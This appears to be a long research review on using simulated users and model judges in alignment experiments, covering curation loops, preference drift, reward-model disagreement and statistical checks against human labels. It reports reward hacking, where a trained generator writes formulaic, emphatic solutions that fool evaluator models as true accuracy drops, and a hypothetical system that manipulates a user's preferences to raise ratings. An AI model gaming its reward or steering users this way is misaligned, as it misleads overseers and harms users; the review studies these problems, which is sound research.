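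One practical result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how users change. Wei and colleagues wanted four classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) to each keep at least 8 percent of the output. They searched for the lowest-cost reference data that would guarantee this even if users never picked those classes. The solution was to use 33 percent reference images, about a quarter of them from each of the four classes, so that the reference images alone supplied each class's 8 percent. After 20 rounds, the four classes had shares of 8.4 to 11.3 percent. Using half real data, split equally among all classes, had a slightly lower cost but left all four below 8 percent.

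### Do people move towards what a model produces?

The update rule assumes that people come to like whatever they see most. Wei and colleagues also discuss versions in which the response levels off for large differences, depends on how similar the output is to the user's taste, or varies randomly. In all of them, the average user still moves towards the output. But people can also get bored. If users moved away from what they had seen too often, even a small departure from a locked-in preference would grow, so the lock-in would be unstable.

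The paper cites human studies to support its assumption. One of them, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. People whose assistant favored social media were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant opposed it were twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

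Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the effect on the writing was larger among those who wrote quickly. But the participants' answers in a later survey also shifted. In the control group, 35 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those with the supportive assistant. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the supportive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

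We can use these figures to roughly estimate an adaptation rate. If we score "good" as 1, undecided as 0 and "not good" as −1, the control group's average is 0.02, and a shift of 0.22 standard deviations is about 0.18 points. Raters found that 86 percent of a sample of the full sentences suggested by the two assistants argued the intended side. If both assistants were equally one-sided, the supportive one would score a little over 0.8 on the same scale. Participants who used it therefore moved about a fifth of the way towards its position in one session, and the estimate for the critical assistant is nearly the same.

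That is far more than the 0.01 in the CIFAR-10 runs, but the two numbers measure different things. Each round of the curation loop is a new generation of models, during which people might have hundreds of sessions or none. Participants also took the survey right after a task of about six minutes, so the shift may have faded within days. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistant very one-sided and chose a topic that few people have firm views on. They didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand because they wanted to avoid committing them to an answer. Instead, they relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

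The experiment also measured an opinion about social media, while the update rule is about which outputs people will pick next. There is some evidence that the two are linked, since participants accepted more suggestions when the model shared their likely prior view. But no participant did a second round with a model retrained on the first round's posts, so the study doesn't show a closed loop.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of a language model increased the number of essays that took no side on the question by nearly 70 percent. This could mean that the writers became less sure of their views, or that they let the model's cautious wording stand. The researchers also had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before such tools were common. The revisions changed the meaning significantly, even when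 the models were told to correct only the grammar, which shows that text can change without any change in the writer. Developers who later train on such essays may mistake the model's influence on the text for a change in what people think.

### Which version of a changing person counts?

Even if a simulated user's preferences changed exactly as people's do, we would still have to decide which preferences to judge the result by. In the example with airplanes and cats, the generator ends up making almost only cats for the user with an adaptation rate of 0.3. The average score falls from 0.05 to almost zero under the user's original preferences, but it is close to the maximum under their new ones. Ferbach and colleagues' conclusion that curation optimizes preferences is therefore true of the new preferences but not the original ones.

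Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study changing preferences in general. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. The sum of his ratings is positive from the third exposure on, so a system that maximizes that sum learns to convert him.

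The obvious remedy is to use only Bob's initial preferences. That protects him if he starts out uninterested. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will even convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find problems with all of them. Six of the eight differ mainly in whose judgment counts:

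| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The final ones | Anything is allowed if the person approves afterwards |
| The initial ones | The person may be held to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person improve on them, and may still influence them |
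| One version singled out as correct | Someone has to decide which version that is |
| All possible versions, which must agree that the system is better than nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

One of the other two objectives forbids any influence on the person's preferences, which can leave the system with almost no allowed actions. The other makes the system plan only one step ahead, so it still rewards clickbait, which works immediately but loses the user's trust later.

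Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing the person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. For both kinds of simulated user, the experiment's design determines the result of this comparison in advance. When labels change on a schedule, the generator causes none of the drift, because the preferences would have changed anyway. In the loop of Wei and colleagues, the generator causes all of it, because only its output changes the user's preferences. With real people, measuring the system's influence requires a control group, such as the one that wrote without an assistant.

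This also affects the case for discounting old labels. Son and colleagues treat the latest preferences as the ones that matter, and note that even a model trained on them will serve later users according to past preferences. Favoring the latest preferences is reasonable if people have learned something new. But if earlier models caused the change, the old labels are the best record of what people wanted before, and NS-DPO gives those labels the least weight.

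The equations can't show whether a change in someone's preferences is welcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about Bob, with the same numbers, can make the influence seem welcome. The update rule of Wei and colleagues represents someone who gradually learns to appreciate an unfamiliar style of painting in the same way as someone worn down by repetition.

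## When does replacing the simulated user reverse the result?

In the curation loop of Ferbach and colleagues, a single user chooses by a fixed score, and without real data the output narrows to that user's favorites. Users of a real site have different tastes, and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* proves that this can produce a stable mix instead of a collapse, even without real data.

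### Two rewards in one loop

For every pick, the simulated user follows a reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and a different reward $r_2$ the rest of the time. This could describe a site where airplane lovers make a share $q$ of the choices and cat lovers make the others. With very many candidates per choice, and with $w_i(x)$ short for $e^{r_i(x)}$, the frequency of an image changes in each round by the factor

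$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = q\,\frac{w_1(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w_1]} + (1-q)\,\frac{w_2(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w_2]}.$$

The separate denominators protect the minority. When airplanes become rare, few pictures please the airplane lovers, so the average of $w_1$ falls and their picks boost each remaining airplane more. A loop with a single reward lacks this effect.

The proof relies on what the researchers call a two-basin landscape:

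- Each reward has a "basin", a region of images that score within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. The two basins don't overlap, and the original generator produces images from both.
- Images outside both basins lose ground in every round, by at least a fixed factor.
- Each reward scores the other basin lower than its own maximum by a gap, $\Delta_1$ or $\Delta_2$.

The gaps determine the leakage, $\kappa_i = e^{-(\Delta_i - 2\varepsilon)}$. It limits how much weight an airplane lover's choice gives to a cat compared with an airplane. If the share of the first basin settles at $a$ (neither 0 nor 1), then

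$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\leq\; a \;\leq\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2},$$

with a negative lower bound counting as 0 and an upper bound above 1 counting as 1. To get the lower bound, ignore the cat lovers' picks. The airplane lovers' picks alone then give airplanes a share of at least $qa/(a+\kappa_1(1-a))$ in the next round. A settled share can't be smaller than that, so $a + \kappa_1(1-a)$ must be at least $q$, which rearranges to the bound. The upper bound comes from the same argument for cats. A further lemma shows that if $q$ lies between $\kappa_1$ and $1-\kappa_2$, the share can't drift to 0 or 1 even if it never settles.

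Suppose airplane lovers make 30 percent of the choices and both groups have the same leakage. If the scores are constant within each basin, the final share is exactly $(q-\kappa(1-q))/(1-\kappa)$, or zero if that is negative.

| Gap in score | Leakage | Bounds on the airplane share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 29.5–30.2% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 19–35% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0–47% | 7% |
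| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0–76% | 0% |

With a gap of 1, the lower bound is zero, so the theorem no longer rules out a collapse, although airplanes remain in this case. They disappear once the leakage exceeds 0.43. The minority therefore needs fairly strong preferences to keep its pictures from disappearing.

With no leakage, the final share is exactly $q$. The researchers interpret this split as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. It maximizes the product of both sides' gains over their worst outcome, with each side's gain raised to the power of its weight. Each group's worst outcome is a generator that makes only what the other group likes. Each group's gain is proportional to its basin's share, so the product is a constant times $a^q(1-a)^{1-q}$, which is largest at $a=q$. The sizes of the gains affect only the constant, so a group's share of the output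 depends on how many of the choices it makes, even if the other group cares ten times as much.

### Pictures that both groups like

The assumption about images outside the basins is the most restrictive, because it excludes good compromises. In the second row of the table, for example, suppose the generator could also make pictures of a cat in a cockpit, which each group scores only 0.2 points below its favorite. Once airplanes and cats had settled at 24 and 76 percent, these pictures would become 44 percent more common in a single round, and they would keep gaining until the generator made nothing else. Training with two rewards would then also end in a collapse, but nearly everybody would like the result.

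The researchers acknowledge this and say that such a compromise should count as a separate basin. It appears in their toy experiment, where the data are points in a plane and each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best point. The generator kept two clusters when the two best points were far apart, but the clusters merged between them when the best points were less than about 2 apart. From the tenth round on, the researchers fitted a generator with exactly two clusters, so the experiment couldn't have produced a third.

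### One classifier for both groups

Researchers who know that people disagree might still train one classifier on everybody's choices. That restores the single reward, and the collapse with it.

With a gap of 2, airplane lovers pick the airplane over the cat 88 percent of the time, and cat lovers do so 12 percent of the time. In the pooled choices, the airplane wins 35 percent of the comparisons. A classifier that fits this rate with the Bradley-Terry model scores cats 0.63 points higher. If the generator starts with half airplanes and half cats, and each choice is again among very many candidates, the share of airplanes develops as follows:

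| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 35% | 29% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| One classifier trained on both | 35% | 22% | 4% | 0.2% | 0% |

The classifier reproduces the pooled choices perfectly, and an experiment that stopped after one round would show no difference. But the classifier doesn't capture that the same people keep choosing airplanes. Testing its accuracy on pairs can't reveal this omission unless the data include who made each choice.

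The number of candidates also matters. If users choose between only two pictures, the pairwise win rates determine the whole loop. Both rows have the same win rates, so both end with only cats. With $K$ candidates, a picture can become at most $K$ times as common in one round, so a group that makes a share $q$ of the choices contributes at most a factor of $qK$. A group with 30 percent of the choices therefore needs at least four candidates to keep a rare class from disappearing, even if it picks that class whenever it can. With a gap of 2, it needs five.

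Midjourney shows four pictures. If users always pick their favorite kind, a group that makes 30 percent of the choices would keep its favorite at 12 percent of the output, while the favorite of a group that makes less than 25 percent would disappear. This loop follows the same equation as the loop with a user who counts similar pictures as one option. The proof in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* covers very large $K$, the number of choices offered, and the paper's test of smaller values starts at 16, so it provides little evidence about sites that offer two or four choices.

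### What the retraining experiments found

The researchers repeated the airplane experiment on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of generator and classifier, but up to five target classes. After 25 rounds, they measured the entropy of the class shares, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if the ten classes are equally common. The entropy was 0.03 with a single reward, 1.10 with two equally frequent rewards, and 1.69 with five. The Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better, improved from 100 with one reward to 78 with two and 36 with five. Most of this improvement probably comes from covering more classes rather than from better pictures, since missing classes raise the distance.

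The results for unequal groups don't fit the theory as well. If one reward governs 30 percent of the choices and leakage is low, the classes should settle near 30 and 70 percent, giving an entropy of 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.036, about the same as with a single reward. In a mix of two classes, the minority would then have a share of roughly 0.6 percent. Very small candidate sets could explain this, but the share of images kept again suggests about 20 candidates. The results are also considerably noisy, since the entropy fell from 0.113 to 0.036 when the minority's share of the choices rose from 20 to 30 percent. The researchers describe the runs as a partial collapse towards the dominant preference. The mix did follow $q$ in the toy experiment, but on CIFAR-10 the evidence against collapse comes from groups of equal or nearly equal size.

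They also replaced the classifier's scores with scores from three learned models: PickScore and ImageReward, which predict people's preferences among generated images, and an aesthetics predictor. With one model selecting, the distance worsened to between 60 and 72. It was 52 to 58 with two models and about 44 with all three.

Another experiment retrained a language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds on 500 texts per round. Selecting only for helpfulness made the texts less safe, and selecting only for safety made them less helpful. Alternating between the two kept both at competitive levels and preserved more varied wording. These experiments show that using several rewards can sustain variety. Their users are all formulas or models, so the experiments don't show how many separate basins people's tastes form.

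### Disagreement as noise

Simulating disagreement doesn't always prevent a collapse. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) also studies raters with different tastes, but it adds random noise to one common score. The noise is independent for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each picture. Knowing that a rater liked the first airplane therefore doesn't help predict the score of the second.

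With very many candidates, the update depends only on each picture's average of $e^{r+\text{noise}}$, and without real data the loop converges to the pictures where that average is highest. If we draw a new airplane lover or cat lover for each picture in the example above, the shares follow the lower row of the table exactly. Both papers model "heterogeneous" preferences, but they reach opposite results because only one of them keeps a rater's taste the same across the candidates.

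Zhao and colleagues also prove that without reference data, small changes to the score can lead to a very different end state. For example, if a classifier scores every airplane 0.01 points above every cat, the generator eventually makes only airplanes. If a second classifier scores every cat 0.01 points above every airplane, the generator eventually makes only cats, even though the two classifiers would be almost impossible to tell apart in a test. Replacing one simulated user with a nearly identical one can therefore reverse the outcome, given enough rounds. The end state is stable if reference data make up more than $1-1/K$ of the training set, the same threshold as in the distance bound of Ferbach and colleagues.

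### Judges that share the proxy's errors

A simulated user that only judges the results can also reverse them. If a gold model and its proxy share errors, for example because both learned from the same comparisons, those errors can completely hide overoptimization. Suppose further training makes the answers 0.3 points worse for people but also adds unneeded length, which both models reward with 0.5 points. The gold score then rises by 0.2, whereas a judge without this bias would record a decline.

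AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt also failed to reproduce the decline, but in that case it was because the labels lacked random errors. Shared errors are harder to fix because adding noise doesn't remove them.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed this kind of failure in a task with known answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability of "Yes". At first, accuracy rose with the reward, from about 30 to over 90 percent, nearly as fast as in training with the true answers.

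With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to write formulaic solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included emphatic claims that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the generator itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Averaging logarithms gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.01, the average log corresponds to a probability of 0.31, while the ordinary average would be 0.75. The generator still found solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. The ensemble's reward kept rising as true accuracy fell, so someone watching only the ensemble would have concluded that training should continue.

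Unlike the proxies in Coste and colleagues' ensemble, these four models come from different developers. They still shared a weakness, possibly a general tendency to agree with confident statements. One evaluator was also the generator, which changed during training, so the four weren't fully independent.

The choice of a single evaluator affected how soon overoptimization appeared. In runs of ordinary length, accuracy peaked and then declined when SmolLM3 or Gemma-3 was the evaluator. Rentschler and Roberts don't report this decline for the other evaluators in the comparison, so a study that used only one of those might have found no overoptimization.

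The most effective remedy was to include the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10 percent and declined only slightly when it was 1 percent. This works for maths problems because someone can write down the correct answer, which is harder for a request such as a cheerful story.

### The same systems under two judges

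Having two judges evaluate the same systems is a direct way to check whether a finding depends on the judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) did this in a study of how to spend a limited budget for preference labels. A gold model, PairRM, labeled pairs of answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was then trained on the labeled pairs with DPO. PairRM and GPT-4 separately compared the resulting models' answers with reference answers on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

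Yang and colleagues first tested which pairs of answers to label. The model wrote eight answers to each instruction, which form 28 pairs, and the researchers calculated how strongly it already favored one answer in each pair over the other. Labeling the pairs where this preference was weakest worked best, followed by random pairs, then pairs where it was strongest. The researchers report the same order whether PairRM or GPT-4 was the judge. This agreement is useful because PairRM also supplied the labels, so it could have favored models that had merely learned its quirks, while GPT-4 had no part in the labeling.

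They also compared three ways of spreading 30,000 instructions over three rounds of training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Instructions per round | PairRM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000 in every round | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

PairRM and GPT-4 rank the top two schedules in opposite orders, but the margins are tiny. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the even schedule's lead under PairRM amounts to about one prompt, and the decreasing schedule's lead under GPT-4 to about three. The increasing schedule comes last under both judges, 0.5 points behind the best schedule under PairRM and 1.4 points behind under GPT-4. The advice not to save most of the budget for the end therefore holds under both judges, but only the GPT-4 results support the paper's slight preference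 for the decreasing schedule.

The results change much more when the second judge is something the user wrote. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, built the Pref-LaMP benchmark from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. A personalized reward model learns to prefer a researcher's own title to the title of a similar abstract by someone else. The reward model then guides a language model in writing a new title by adding its score to the language model's log probability for each possible next token. Rezk, Pan and colleagues compared these new titles with the real ones using ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap.

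The table shows three of the reward models, each guiding the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The middle column shows how often each reward model scored a title it had guided above one written without guidance.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of titles | Wins according to itself | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE (personalized) | 65.6% | 73.7% | 45.9–46.0 |
| MPU-Avg (personalized) | 67.3% | 69.9% | 45.9–46.0 |
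| Standard, one for all users | 85.0% | 99.9% | 45.9–46.0 |

The standard reward model is far ahead of the other two when judged by accuracy or by its own scores, but all three are tied when judged against the real titles. Another method, GenARM, scored its own titles higher than titles written without guidance in at least 99.8 percent of cases, even though its titles were slightly less similar to the real ones.

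Across all methods, Kendall's tau between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.15 and −0.11, depending on the size of the language model. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. At −0.15, the rankings put about 43 percent of pairs of methods in the same order. With around ten methods, unrelated rankings often produce values like that, so the comparison with real titles shows no clear relation between the rankings rather than a reversal.

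There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by matching the topic, without learning anything about the author's style. That could explain why a single model for all users did so well. Second, ROUGE-1 isn't circular, but it is a rough measure of preference, because an author may have liked a title that shares few words with the original.

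The approach that scored highest put a few of the author's earlier titles, chosen for relevance, into the prompt. With the largest language model, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 48.9, about 3 points more than the best reward-guided method. Testing the accuracy of reward models would not have revealed this, because the approach doesn't use a reward model.

Rezk and colleagues also found a case where two criteria agreed on the winner. On summaries of Reddit posts, they measured the accuracy of the reward model alone and of the combined score that guides the writing. Among the methods that can guide writing in this way, LoRE came first on both, at about 83 and 81 percent. The rest of the order matched only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31.

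### Whose opinions does a judge express?

Reward models can disagree because they have learned different people's opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every possible answer to questions on controversial topics. She converted the scores into percentages using the Luce rule's formula and compared these with real respondents' answers. She rated the match from 0 (the largest possible difference) to 1 (identical percentages).

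For the respondents in PRISM, the match ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the demographic group did. Part of this range may come from the scale of the scores. If a model gives two answers scores of 1 and 0, the formula yields 73 and 27 percent. Tripling the scores yields 95 and 5 percent. If people are split 70 to 30, the first result looks like an excellent match and the second a poor one, although the same answer scores higher in both.

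The reward models were more alike in which demographic groups they match best. On questions from American opinion surveys, their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). People from the American South with less formal education were among the best matched. Three of the seven reward models come from the same project, OpenAssistant, which may account for some of the similarity.

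These findings help explain the comparisons of judges. Win rates can change with the judge because models differ in how closely they match people overall, while the order of methods can stay the same because the models lean towards the same groups. But two judges with the same leaning will also agree when they are both wrong about everyone else, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

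The models differed on stereotypes. When the text didn't answer a question, such as which of two men planted a bomb, some tended to score the stereotyped answer higher, and others a reply that the answer can't be known. If one chatbot guesses here and another declines to, the choice of judge could decide which wins. Elle found no evidence that describing a target group in the prompt moves a reward model away from its built-in biases, so researchers who need a judge with other opinions can't count on getting one by rewording the prompt.

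## How can a simulated user be tested against people?

Two models can agree because they share the same mistakes, so researchers need human judgments to find out whether either model resembles people. Researchers can compare a model with people at three levels, each of which justifies a different use of the simulated user.

| Level | What researchers compare | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
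| Single pairs | How often the simulated user and people pick the same output | Labeling more pairs of the same kind |
| Rankings | Whether both put finished generators in the same order | Comparing similar training methods |
| Training | Whether quality rises and falls in the same way when each of them supplies the labels and judges the results | Claims about overoptimization or curation loops |

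Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, observe that many studies never measure how well a model's labels match people's. Those that do usually report accuracy or a correlation, which tests only agreement on single items.

### Why agreement on pairs is not enough

Tests on single pairs normally use ordinary outputs, so they can miss errors on the unusual outputs that training selects for. Suppose that 1 percent of a generator's answers flatter the reader and say nothing useful. The simulated user always prefers such an answer to a normal one, and people never do. On all other pairs, the simulated user and people agree 80 percent of the time. Only about 2 percent of random pairs contain a flattering answer, so overall agreement is 78.4 percent. Researchers would need about 5,000 pairs to reliably tell that from 80 percent. But if the simulated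 user picks the best of 300 answers, 95 percent of its picks are flattering answers that people would reject.

A ranking test can miss the same flaw. If the generators in the test use best-of-4 or best-of-8, at most 8 percent of their outputs are flattering, so their ranking probably doesn't change. The test reveals the flaw only if at least one generator has been optimized much more heavily.

A simulated user doesn't need high agreement with people on individual pairs to pass a test at the training level either. In AlpacaFarm, flipping a quarter of the labels from a single GPT-4 prompt made training on them behave more like training on people's labels, although flipping that many lowers their agreement with people from 65 to about 58 percent.

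The simplest test at the training level is to have people compare snapshots, as Bai and colleagues describe. If the simulated user rates later snapshots as better when people rate them as worse, it has failed. A full test also needs a second generator trained on human labels, because training with the simulated user may produce a different generator than training with people would.

### What does it cost to ask people?

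If people truly prefer one generator's outputs with probability $p$, the number of comparisons that researchers need to distinguish this from a tie is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

| True win rate | Human comparisons needed |
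|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

With about 385 comparisons, a measured win rate of 55 percent would be barely significant, so a study of that size would miss a true win rate of 55 percent about half the time.

At the prices Dubois and colleagues give, 780 human labels cost about $235, so price is a weak reason not to ask people when testing for one fairly large difference. The cost rises quickly when differences are small or there are many generators to compare. If researchers compare each of two methods with a common reference instead of with each other, they need about 1,560 judgments per method to distinguish win rates of 55 and 50 percent. The formula also assumes independent comparisons, so 780 judgments about the same ten prompts would provide much less information.

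### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of judgment. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a general method for this. Applied to win rates, people judge $n$ pairs, and the simulated user judges the same pairs and $N$ others. Let $y_i$ be 1 if people prefer the new generator's output in pair $i$ and 0 if they don't, and let $f(x_i)$ be the simulated user's verdict on the same pair. The corrected win rate is

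$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr).$$

The first term is the simulated user's win rate on the large set, written $\tilde x_i$. The second is its average error on the pairs that people also judged.

Suppose a classifier's judgments give a win rate of 60 percent on 10,000 pairs. On 400 further pairs, its judgments give 61 percent, while people's give 52. The classifier's win rate is therefore 9 points too high, and the corrected estimate is $60 - 9 = 51$ percent. The uncorrected estimate of 60 percent is probably wrong, even though its margin of error is only 1 point.

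The 95 percent interval around the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}.$$

If the classifier and people disagree on 35 percent of pairs, the variance of $f-y$ is $0.35 - 0.09^2 = 0.342$, and the interval is ±5.8 points. The 400 human labels alone give 52 percent with an interval of ±4.9 points, so adding the 10,000 classifier labels makes the result less precise.

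Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In large samples, the best weight, $\lambda^*$, gives an estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.29, the estimate is 51.7 percent, and the interval is ±4.7 points. The variance is only about 9 percent lower than with human labels alone, so the 10,000 classifier labels add about as much precision as 38 more human labels would.

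### Why human-level agreement saves so little

When the model labels far more pairs than people do, the share of human labels it can save is about the squared correlation between its judgments and theirs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this for comparisons of translation systems, where each judgment is the difference between two systems' scores. For yes-or-no verdicts with win rates near 50 percent, the correlation is $1-2D$, where $D$ is the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree.

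| Disagreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 35% | 9% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 15% | 49% |
| 5% | 81% |

The original method, with a weight of 1, beats human labels alone only if disagreement is below about 25 percent.

Two people who judge the same pairs of chatbot answers may well disagree on about 35 percent of them, as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did. At that rate, using another person's labels as predictions would save only 9 percent of the labels needed from raters, so a simulated user can match human agreement and still save little. Even a model that gave the exact share of people who prefer each answer would save only 30 percent, because it couldn't predict which answer the next rater would prefer. To save that much, it would have to output the share rather than just the preferred answer, which is a reason to use graded scores where they exist.

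Gao, Sicilia and Shi point out that the saving in human labels doesn't measure how well a model agrees with people. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a model that always picked the opposite of what people prefer would save nearly all the labels but be useless as a simulated user in training.

### When the correction stops working

In the basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that both sets of pairs come from the same distribution. Human labels from the start of training therefore can't correct the simulated user's verdicts on later outputs. In the flattery example, 400 pairs from the original generator would contain about eight flattering answers, so the correction would be far too small for outputs chosen from 300. Researchers need new human labels for each stage of training they want to assess.

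The model must also be independent of the human labels used to correct it. A reward model trained on the 400 labels would make unusually few errors on those pairs, and its errors elsewhere would go uncorrected. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also assumes this independence when it applies the method to simulated survey respondents.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the final score differently, using the judge's error rates. The figures in the example imply that the classifier reports a win in 75 percent of the pairs that people call wins and 46 percent of those they call losses. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the classifier should report $0.75\,\theta + 0.46\,(1-\theta)$. Setting this equal to its 60 percent gives a win rate of 49 percent, compared with 51 from the other correction. The results differ because this method divides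 by the gap between 0.75 and 0.46, which turns the one-point difference between the classifier's win rates in the two samples into more than three points. The method allows the true win rate to change between the samples but assumes that the error rates stay the same, and overoptimization changes them.

Removing a supposed bias from the judge without human labels is risky, because a preference for length, for example, is a bias only if people don't share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. People also tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and when the researchers removed the influence of length, recovery of the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles.

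### Can a model replace an annotator?

Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining ones.
3. Test whether the model trails the annotator by less than a margin $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.

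The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. The researchers set the margin at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money and so justifies accepting worse performance.

The margin, which differs for experts and crowdworkers, can decide the outcome. Suppose that on 100 items the model and one annotator tie on 70, the annotator is better on 18 and the model is better on 12, so the model trails by 0.06. If the annotator is an expert, the model would succeed, because this result is 2.6 standard errors from the margin. If the annotator is a crowdworker, the model would fail with the same record, because the result is only 0.7 standard errors from the margin.

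The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. This task is the closest of the ten to what simulated users do in alignment experiments. In the main results, no model passed against any of the three experts, although GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68 percent of the time.

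These models are now old. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested 18 newer ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. Their test doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ the agreement with the model included, the model passes when

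$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1-R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95 percent of the draws. The model may therefore increase disagreement by up to a tenth.

With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. That rose to 95 when the researchers counted each model's best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The test itself can be checked on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which adds human labels to CIFAR-10 photographs whose correct class is known. There, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

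A pass means little when people hardly agree. If a random guesser replaces one of three annotators, only one of the three pairs still consists of two people, so agreement falls to about a third of its original value. When human agreement is 0.3, the loss is 0.2, which exceeds the margin of 0.07, so the guesser fails. When human agreement is 0.05, the loss is only 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so the guesser can pass. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random models pass only when human agreement is below about 0.1, and they recommend the test only when it is at least 0.2. Most of their preference datasets for generated outputs fall below 0.2, including one for images at 0.12.

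A model can also pass the test by matching the larger of two groups of people but not the smaller one. Testing it against each group separately would reveal this, if the data include each person's group.

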